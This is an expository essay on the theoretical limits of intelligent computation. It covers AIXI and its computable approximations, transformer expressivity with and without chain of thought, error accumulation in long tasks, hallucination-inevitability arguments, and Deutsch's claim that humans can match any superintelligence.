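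The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any given output by at most a constant. The choice of machine therefore has little effect on prediction in the long run. A 1,000-bit interpreter, for example, adds at most 693 to the bound on total squared error.

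The choice of universal machine can affect an agent permanently, because the data it receives depend on what it does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives heavy weight to worlds in which any departure from a fixed policy leads to zero reward from then on. If these worlds have 99 per cent of the weight and the highest possible reward is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01. If following the policy is worth 0.02, AIXI therefore sticks to it and never gathers the evidence that would show that departing doesn't lead to zero reward. The policy can be any computable one, such as always pressing the same button.

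With another choice of machine, an AIXI with a finite lifetime assigns every action the same value. If one machine defines AIXI and another defines the intelligence measure, AIXI can score close to the minimum. So AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a choice of machine, and unlimited computation doesn't help make that choice. Some machines seem more natural than others, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that rules out the ones that cause these problems.

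An agent that explores more would escape the trap. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a limit-computable agent whose reward, averaged over time, approaches the best still available. In an example of Hutter's, the first action leads either to maximum reward for ever or to none, and the agent has no evidence about which action does which, so no agent can do well in both versions of that world. An agent that chooses wrongly still meets the thesis's standard, because nothing it does afterwards could earn any reward.

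### Levin's search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

AIXI searches through all programs at no cost. Several real algorithms also search through all programs, but pay for it.

Leonid Levin's 1973 search algorithm works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. It runs every program at once, giving a program of length l a 2^-l share of the time, and checks each output until one is right. If some program of length l finds the answer in a given time, Levin's search takes at most 2^l times as long, including the time for checking. Since l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, the search is as fast as the best possible method apart from a constant factor. If the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hold, Levin's search already finds solutions to satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in subexponential time.

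The difficulty is the size of the constant. If a 100-bit program would find the answer in a million steps, the bound for Levin's search is about 10^36 steps, which would take 40 billion years at 10^18 steps a second.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, got rid of most of this factor. His algorithm starts with any correct program for a problem, however slow. It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones which show that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time. It spends another 10 per cent working out what those time limits are for the input at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest limit, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that it can change to a better program between runs. The total time is at most

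5 t(x) + d × T(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any such program on input x, T(x) is the time needed to compute that limit, and d and c don't depend on x. The doubling wastes at most a factor of 4, and the 80 per cent share turns this into 5.

For large enough inputs, this algorithm takes at most about 5 times as long as any method that anyone will ever prove correct and fast. But the constant c is roughly 40 × 2^(p+1) × p² steps, where p is the length of the shortest suitable proof in bits. For a proof of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, c is more than 10^3,000 steps. The algorithm has no advantage until the input is so large that other methods take even longer than that.

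### AIXItl

Hutter (2003) applies a similar idea to agents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of length at most l and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.

1. Go through all possible proofs up to a fixed length, and keep each program with a proof that it never overestimates its reward.
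2. Discard the programs longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a bad program from being chosen because of an inflated estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as any agent within the limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem doesn't cover agents that lack such a proof, even if they act well. Large neural networks are probably among them, since proving anything about their future rewards is very hard.

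AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. If t is also a million, each action takes about 10^307 steps. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe has performed at most 10^120 operations in its history. For an agent with a trillion 16-bit parameters, l would have to be about 16 trillion bits, and 2^l would have almost five trillion digits. Checking the proofs before the first action would usually take even longer, because a proof about a program is typically longer than the program.

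### An approximation that can play Pacman

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary computer, and described it in a 2011 journal article. It replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts, learning and planning. For learning, it considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. A data-compression method called context tree weighting can average over an enormous number of such rules without listing them. For planning, it samples possible futures and spends most of its samples on promising actions. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward), complete planning would require considering 64^10, or about 10^18, futures to look ten cycles ahead.

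Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is far from AIXI's ability to learn any computable world, since the agent cannot detect a rule that depends on something outside its window of recent bits. Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games. In 2015, DeepMind reported that a single algorithm had learned 49 Atari games, but it used a neural network and owed little to AIXI.

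### Theories that start from limited resources

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked which program would do best on a given machine in a given range of environments, an approach they called bounded optimality. They did this instead of defining the best action first and then looking for an approximation that a real machine could compute. Suppose a robot has one second to sort each letter. One program reads an address in two seconds with 95 per cent accuracy, and another takes half a second with 70 per cent accuracy. The second program is better on this machine because the first takes too long, but a machine twice as fast could run the first in time and would do better with it.

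If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, a best one always exists, and the machine has the resources to run it. But the definition doesn't provide a way to find that program, and searching through all programs would be as impractical as AIXItl. Russell and Subramanian therefore also studied a looser standard, under which a program running on a machine faster by some constant factor need only match the best one on hard enough problems.

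This makes it easier to deal with unknown deadlines. If a program must know in advance how long it has, an agent can run it for 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. If the deadline comes just before the 8-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the agent has the result of the 4-second run. On a machine four times as fast, that result would be as good as the original machine could have produced if the agent had known the deadline.

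Logical induction deals with another limit, the time available to work out what one's beliefs imply. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof, so it can't explain how confident a mathematician should be that P ≠ NP. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and co-authors treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements. No polynomial-time trading strategy may make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarises the requirement.

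Suppose that each day the market prices a share that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is 7, with a new digit each day, always too far out for any trader to compute. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could sell one share a day. It would pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so its profit would average 40 cents a day and grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast trader can find a pattern in the digits.

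Garrabrant and co-authors prove that a program can compute such prices, so logical induction is computable, unlike AIXI. But it is not feasible, because their method searches for each day's prices by brute force and has to consider every combination of truth values that the theorem prover hasn't ruled out. For 100 undecided claims, there can be 2^100 combinations. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so the price on any particular day may be badly wrong.

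### Agents inside their environment

AIXI has a flaw that faster hardware could not fix. It models the world as separate from itself, affected only by its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body. AIXI could learn that a falling anvil changes what it observes, but none of its hypotheses describe an anvil changing how AIXI chooses its actions.

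A direct remedy is to predict actions and observations together, as one sequence that the world produces. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyses this version, called "joint AIXI", and proves some results in its favour and some against it.

A related problem is that AIXI considers only computable worlds, and a world that contains a second AIXI isn't computable. If two AIXIs played against each other, neither one's hypotheses would include the true world, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. The paper proposes an agent that also predicts its own actions, so it can use what it learns about itself to predict similar agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, this extension allows for worlds that contain other universal agents.

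An earlier approach, from 2015, gives all the agents a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. A machine that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts would normally cause a contradiction. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions about such a machine at random, so the machine takes each action half of the time and the oracle's odds are correct. No agent of this kind that can learn every computable world is itself computable, because a world containing a copy of the agent could always defeat it.

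### What an uncomputable ideal can show

Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at, and argues that it reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without explaining how to build one. In their view, training a current language model can count as a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction, because a model that learns to predict text also learns to compress it. If the model gives a symbol a probability of 1/8, recording that symbol takes 3 bits, and a more likely symbol takes fewer. But they admit that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress, and that the argument for scaling up current methods is incomplete.

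Critics object that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong target for a system that has to work in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI controlled, because a system built with knowledge of roads would do better. Hutter answers that AIXI could receive the same knowledge as data in its first few cycles. This is a fair reply for most choices of universal machine, but not for bad ones. The more serious criticism is that AIXI assumes away most of what makes AI difficult, which is choosing what to compute in limited time. Calling the computational problem "mere" overlooks a factor of 10^301 in computation.

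AIXI is still useful for separating limits of information from limits of computation. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA. The public key determines the secret one, so AIXI could read the message at once, but AIXItl would first have to factor the key, which would take impractically long. AIXI's ability to do something is therefore no evidence that a superintelligence could do it. AIXI's failures are better evidence of what a superintelligence couldn't do. If AIXI's data hold no clue to someone's password, for example, it can only guess, and a superintelligence with the same data could do no better.

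## Language models as Turing machines

AIXI exists only as a definition, but language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on ordinary chips, so they can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. Whether they can compute everything a Turing machine can depends on how much a model may write before it answers, and on what happens to text that no longer fits in its context window.

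### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

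Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But the number of layers is the same for every question, however many steps the answer requires. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass can therefore solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input and each gate can test whether enough of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have a precision proportional to log n bits for n tokens, which is a small multiple of 20 bits for a million tokens. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed that the limit also holds at precisions far beyond anything practical.

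Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as "swap the first and the fourth". To find the final order, a person would go through the swaps one at a time. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too small, unless a faster method exists. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, note that theorists widely believe this kind of problem is outside TC⁰.

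Nobody has proved this. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that it is not even known whether TC⁰ is smaller than P. The permanent is an exception. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a strict form of TC⁰ cannot compute it, and Chiang's result places a single pass inside that form.

The limit also implies little about inputs of ordinary length. If each layer did one round of combining, 20 layers would be enough for a million swaps. Other problems seem to need many more rounds. One is to work out everything that follows from a set of rules of the form "if p and q, then r", where each conclusion may be needed for the next. Nobody knows how to compress a long series of such deductions into a few parallel rounds.

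### Writing intermediate steps

A model can get round the limit of its fixed number of layers by writing out its working, known as a chain of thought. It adds each token it produces to the text and runs again on the longer text, so each run can build on the results of earlier ones. Li and colleagues explain that with T intermediate steps, the model can do about T calculations in succession. The text also serves as memory. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time to the order it has just written.

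A transformer can imitate a Turing machine in the same way, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the machine starts on square 0 and its first three steps are "write 1, move right", "write 0, move right" and "write 1, move left". Its moves add up to one square right, so it is now on square 1. It was last there for its second step, when it wrote a 0, so it is now reading a 0. Attention can both add up the moves and find the last visit to the square, which gives the model what it needs to choose the next rule. The model never stores the tape, because it can reconstruct any square from the history of the steps.

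The number of steps determines how much this helps. The table shows the results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| about n | everything a finite automaton can, and at most what a Turing machine can in roughly n² steps |
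| polynomial in n | exactly P |

A logarithmic number of steps may add no computational power, since later proofs put that case inside TC⁰ too. According to the last row, a transformer with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, so it can't solve every 3-SAT formula unless P = NP.

The proof that a transformer can solve every problem in P, given polynomially many steps, makes some idealised assumptions. Attention gives equal weight to the highest-scoring tokens and none to the rest, no token attends to itself, and a standard normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. Polynomially many steps can also produce a lot of text, since n² steps for a question of n = 1,000 tokens come to a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model polynomially many times is probably infeasible in practice.

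### What the universality proofs assume

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved this for models that calculate with fractions of unlimited precision, whereas real models typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer. The proof also uses "hard" attention, which ignores everything but the highest-scoring tokens. Real models use "softmax" attention, which gives every token some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey includes a 2026 proof that covers softmax attention.

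In these proofs, the model can still attend to everything written so far, however long the text becomes. A real model has a context window, a fixed maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most such proofs are therefore about a family of models, with bigger windows or more precise numbers for longer inputs. A universal machine has to be one fixed system that handles inputs of every length. They show that whether a fixed model is universal depends mainly on what happens when the text outgrows the window.

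| Method for long texts | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| the model replaces older text with a short summary | at most a finite automaton |
| the window slides along the text, and each new token goes at the end | a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| the model can read and write an unlimited external memory | universal |

In the first case, everything the system remembers about the earlier text must fit in the window, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are the same. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) come to a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on numbers of every length, but that for any Turing machine there is an agent with decision, execution and memory modules that computes the same thing.

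As with a laptop's memory, the context window's finite size matters little in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens can have 10^5,000,000 different contents.

### A universal machine in a prompt

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether an existing model could act as a universal machine without changing its weights. They used a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 that works on a string of symbols. In each round, the system looks up the first two symbols in a list of rules, adds the one or two symbols given by the rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "ab gives c", for example, the string abb becomes bbc. The string acts as a queue and replaces the Turing machine's tape.

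The researchers translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They then wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contained all the rules. In each round, a simple loop outside the model gives it this prompt followed by the two symbols at the front of the string, then adds its reply to the end of the string. The researchers switched off random sampling, so that the same input should always produce the same reply, and tested the rules one by one. Gemini applied all 2,027 correctly. Each round depends only on the two symbols at the front, so these tests cover every round of every possible computation.

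Only 16 of the rules add two symbols. The rest add one and delete one, so the string stays the same length. Without those 16 rules, the string could never grow, and the system's memory would be limited to the length of its input. The unlimited memory that makes the system universal is therefore in the string, outside the model.

This computer is extremely slow. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated machine one square to the right takes about 980,000 rounds, and the model must process the full list of rules in every round. A table with 2,027 rows could replace Gemini, which shows that a system can be universal without being intelligent. Schuurmans and colleagues also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal before any training, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call this conjecture extreme and have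 not proved it.

### Errors at every step

Proofs that a language model can simulate a Turing machine assume that it carries out every step correctly, but a real model makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the length of the task. If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. For a million steps, the chance is less than 1 in 10^400. To have an even chance over a million steps, the model could make only about one mistake in every 1.5 million steps. These figures assume that the model never corrects a mistake.

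The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because the length of its solution is easy to adjust. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575 for 20.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to several "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They allowed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. *Rethinking the Illusion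 of Thinking* (2025) reports that the sharp decline in the Tower of Hanoi began at about 8 disks.

Critics objected to the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the test puzzles had no solution. Others needed answers that were too long. If a move takes ten tokens, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. The revised version of Apple's paper answers the objection about length by leaving out towers of more than 12 disks and noting that the collapse came at 7 or 8, where the moves would take at most about 2,500 tokens.

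The objection about difficulty is harder to answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a long solution need not be a hard one, since choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. These tests were preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Small errors could still explain much of the collapse, though not why the models wrote less. At 98 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of making 255 correct moves in a row is only 0.6 per cent.

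By November 2025, another group had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the method, in which each call to a language model makes only one move. The system discards replies that show signs of trouble and collects answers for each move until one leads the others by a set number of votes.

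Voting is very effective if mistakes are independent. Suppose each answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the system waits until one answer leads by three votes. Even if every mistake favours the same wrong answer, the chance that it wins is (0.001/0.999)³, or about one in a billion. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99.9 per cent.

Splitting the task also stops mistakes from spreading, because a model that sees only the current position can't be misled by its own earlier text. *LEAD* (2026) makes this point about the same puzzle. But voting works only where the right answer is the most common one. If a model usually gets a particular step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Someone also has to know how to split the task into small steps. That is easy for the Tower of Hanoi, but for an unsolved problem in mathematics it may be most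 of the work.

### Tools, code and files

A model that can run code can write a program of a few lines instead of making a million moves itself. An ordinary processor can then run the program in seconds, with a negligible chance of error at each step. A mistake in the program would affect the whole run, but the model can first test it on three disks, which takes seven moves. The model can also save exact notes in files and read them back instead of relying on a summary.

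Cui and colleagues point out that a system with a tool for running Python programs is universal regardless of the model, because the tool is already universal. As usual, this assumes unlimited memory. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can summarise old text when the context window fills up, but they can also edit files and run programs. What they can compute therefore depends on the computer they use and on whether the model writes the right program.

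So the TC⁰ limit would hardly restrict a superintelligence built from transformers, unless it had to answer in a single pass. It could write intermediate steps or run a program whenever a question needed more computation than one pass allows.

### Expressing, learning and running an algorithm

People often confuse three claims about language models. One is that a transformer can express a task such as long addition, meaning that some choice of weights would make it add correctly. The chain-of-thought theorems are claims of this kind, and they hold whether or not anyone could find those weights.

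The claim that a model has learned to add is stronger, because it means that training found suitable weights. Pérez and colleagues warn that universality does not guarantee this. A model trained on 10-digit sums may have learned a method that fails on 50-digit ones. Theorems about the intractability of learning don't settle whether training will succeed either, because they usually concern worst-case data, as the Ingenia theorem about human-like behaviour does.

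A model that has learned a correct method may not run it reliably. People who know long addition still make slips in a 1,000-digit sum, and only testing can show how often a model makes them. Apple's experiment measured this kind of reliability. It gives little reason to doubt that transformers can express the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which the theorems show is possible with enough steps and a large enough context window.

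### Must a model sometimes be wrong?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate, that is, present false statements as facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a diagonal argument, like the one about the halting problem. It numbers the models in some class 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbers all possible questions the same way. It then defines the "correct" answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 0 answers "yes" to question 0, the correct answer is "no". Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The proof can also match each model with infinitely many questions, which makes every model wrong infinitely often.

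Others have drawn sweeping conclusions from this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible and that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) describes, for every model, a "nemesis" question that the model cannot answer correctly.

The mathematics doesn't support such strong claims. The proof defines its correct answers to contradict the models, so it doesn't apply to questions whose answers are already fixed, such as when a battle took place. The answers it defines are also computable, so some program outside the list gets all of them right. The proof therefore shows only that for every model, there is some set of answers that it gets wrong. The theorem about the halting problem is much stronger, because it gives one fixed set of answers that no program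 gets entirely right.

A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. If it is wrong only about questions 1, 10, 100 and so on, it makes just ten mistakes in the first billion questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorems but argues that mistakes can still be rare enough not to matter. It compares the situation to uncomputable functions, whose existence has not stopped computers from being useful.

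Under the theorems, "I don't know" also counts as a mistake unless it happens to be the correct answer. A superintelligence allowed to decline could avoid false answers, even to halting questions, by answering only when it had a sound proof.

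## A person with pencil and paper: does universality put humans level with a superintelligence?

Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by rote, so a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation that a language model can. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further and argues that no AI could have thoughts that are beyond people.

### Deutsch's argument

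In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an AGI (an AI with the full range of human abilities) can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He adds that technology can equalise both, because people can use better hardware to speed up their own thinking.

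In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch splits the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that even if love or mathematical insight needed a special part of the brain, that part would only send signals and adjust chemicals. A device that computed the right signals could therefore do the same job for someone born without it.

On the software side, Deutsch answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He argues that if we lack something else, the world is not explicable, and he considers believing that "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He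 thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood, and he guesses that every true AI would be one too.

The claim about computing is strong because it assumes only that a Turing machine can simulate a brain. Deutsch bases this assumption on physics. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as finely as you like.

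The claim about explaining doesn't follow from universality. A universal machine runs the programs that people give it, whereas an explainer has to come up with new ideas. A new laptop is universal, for example, but it doesn't create explanations. In the same essay, Deutsch treats creating explanations as a separate ability that nobody yet knows how to program. But then he has no theorem showing that everyone with this ability has it in full. His reply to Rees also leaves out the possibility that an idea could be natural, and clear to some minds, while even its simplest explanation is too long or tangled for a person to follow.

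Patel objects that people already differ in what they can explain. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans had literacy too low to total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, such differences come from culture and interests. An English speaker may never learn Mandarin, though nothing in his brain prevents it. Patel then points to identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that adults might treat both twins alike because of some trait nobody has noticed. That is possible, but he can't say what the trait is. Even so, twin studies can't show what someone could learn in a thousand years, because they measure what people achieve in ordinary lives.

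### Is there a universal form of intelligence?

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall calls a learner universal if it can improve itself without limit. Being able to build its equal is not enough, because a person might build an AI as intelligent as a person, which might build another, and so on for ever without improvement.

Hall gives three arguments against universality. First, animals learn, but only up to a limit, and chimpanzees will never build an AI of their own level however long they work at it. People also learn fastest in childhood and then slow down. Second, AI programs that were supposed to improve themselves had all stopped improving by the time he wrote. Third, every fast learner needs a bias, a preference for some ideas over others. A program that considers only straight lines can learn a line from two points, but it will never learn a curve.

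The argument from the record of failed programs is now the weakest of these, because AlphaZero later went from random play to superhuman chess by playing against itself, although it improved only at the games it was set. The argument from bias is harder to dismiss. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which considers every program, and Hall counts this in favour of universality because he sees no barrier to ever better approximations. But AIXItl shows that the amount of computation such approximations need can be a barrier.

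Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of a universal learner. An individual can spend a whole career with the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases, and some of its members will eventually find one that fits. Science has already taken people well past their inborn intuitions about solid ground and up and down. A human-level AI could be copied to form such a community. Hall suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, yet he concludes that machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

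His argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for one person with a pencil. A few centuries of progress without reaching a limit also can't show that science has none.

### One token by hand

An open language model lets us measure the quantitative difference. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, so anyone can look up the numbers needed to run it by hand. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the model has a trillion of these numbers, called parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at once.

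For each active parameter, the person has to do one multiplication and add the result to a running total. That makes two operations, so one token takes about 10^11 of them, ignoring the extra work of attention. At one operation a second, day and night, the person would finish the token in about 3,100 years. A reply of 300 tokens would take more than 900,000 years. (Mistral's documentation gives 52 billion active parameters, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which would add about 200 years per token.)

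These figures overstate the person's speed, because few people can multiply two three-digit numbers in a second. Someone who made one mistake in every 10,000 operations would also make about ten million mistakes per token. The weights alone would fill a billion pages at 1,000 numbers a page. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second could do the arithmetic for one token in a ten-thousandth of a second.

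This would not trouble Deutsch, who allows for differences in speed, but the differences he sets aside are enormous. A person can match the model in the sense of computability theory, which ignores time, but can't produce a single word of its reply within a lifetime.

### Does quality reduce to speed?

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary tasks. Each form is best at different tasks, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the others, so in the long run all three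 could do the same things.

Speed alone would matter a great deal. Hall estimates that an AI running a thousand times as fast as a person could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

How much extra people help depends on how well the work can be divided. If all eight billion people divided the arithmetic for one token of Mistral Large 4 perfectly, each doing one operation a second, they would need about 12 seconds. In practice, they would spend far longer passing results from one layer to the next. Research may be even harder to divide. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another replies that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the discussion had data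 that could separate the two explanations.

Quality superintelligence is the hard case for Deutsch. On ordinary hardware it is a program, so a person with a copy and enough time and paper could run it. In that sense, quality reduces to speed. But a person without the program would have to find it, and a blind search would take far too long. Even Levin's search might need a computer about 10^301 times as fast to match a program of only 1,000 bits.

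People can find good methods by thinking instead of searching blindly, as Bellman did for the travelling salesman problem. For 100 cities, someone who tried every order would need a computer about 10^124 times as fast to finish as soon as someone using Bellman's method. "Quality" refers to whatever allows a mind to find such methods without trying everything, and no realistic amount of extra speed can replace it. The methods people have found show that they have some of this ability, but not that they have as much of it as any mind could.

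### Building the other machine

Deutsch has a better answer to the slowness of hand calculation, which is to build the faster machine. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, turns an argument of Deutsch's into a theorem. Suppose a computer includes a workshop that can build any other machine from a description. To imitate machine i on input x, it builds i and passes x to it. The total cost is at most

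T(i, x) + c,

where T(i, x) is what machine i would have used by itself and c is the cost of building it. The cost c doesn't depend on the input. If the building takes ten years and the machine answers each question in one second, a million questions take ten years and about 12 days.

The theorem covers time, memory and any other resource for which a whole run uses no more than the sum of what its parts use. It also requires that setting the input aside during the building uses at most a fixed extra amount of the resource. Dewey gives a working example in which the "machines" are programs on a Turing machine's tape and the workshop is another program that writes them there. For physical machines he offers only a plausibility argument. People already build machines with other machines, so a factory that combined all our manufacturing abilities could probably make anything humanity could ever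 build. No present-day computer is flexible enough, and computers can still be slower by a polynomial factor when they imitate one another.

This supports Deutsch's view that technology can equalise speed and memory, but only for someone who has both the hardware and the program. Once the workshop has built the superintelligence, the imitator has the same hardware as the original and no longer relies on pencil and paper. The workshop also needs a complete description of the machine. Dewey's theorem guarantees that a suitable description exists for every machine but provides no way to find it.

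It is also unclear what the owner of the workshop has gained. A chimpanzee who pressed the button to start the workshop would have a superintelligence too, but would understand no more than before.

### A table that could hold any conversation

If only computability mattered, a machine could also pass for a person without anything we would call thinking. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. People decide whether someone is conscious after a limited exchange, certainly less than 10^20 bits. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each. Even a finite automaton could use this table, so computability theory can't rule out a program that passes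 the test.

No such table could exist. A short sentence has about 60 letters, which come to 300 bits at five bits per letter. There are about 2 × 10^90 different strings of that length, more than the 10^90 bits that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe.

Aaronson concludes that the interesting question is how many resources a program needs. He suggests that anyone who wants to deny that computers can match people could speculate that every program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the table is essentially the best one can do. Computers would then be unable to match people in practice, which would not contradict Turing. Nobody can disprove this at present, but there is little evidence for it, and a brain can hold such a conversation with about 10^14 connections between its cells.

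Language models are further evidence against it. Mistral Large 4 can process up to a million tokens at once. A table would need a row for each of the 10^5,000,000 or so possible texts of that length, whereas the model can reply to any of them using a trillion numbers. Its replies may not be as good as a person's, but it writes sensible answers to questions nobody has asked before.

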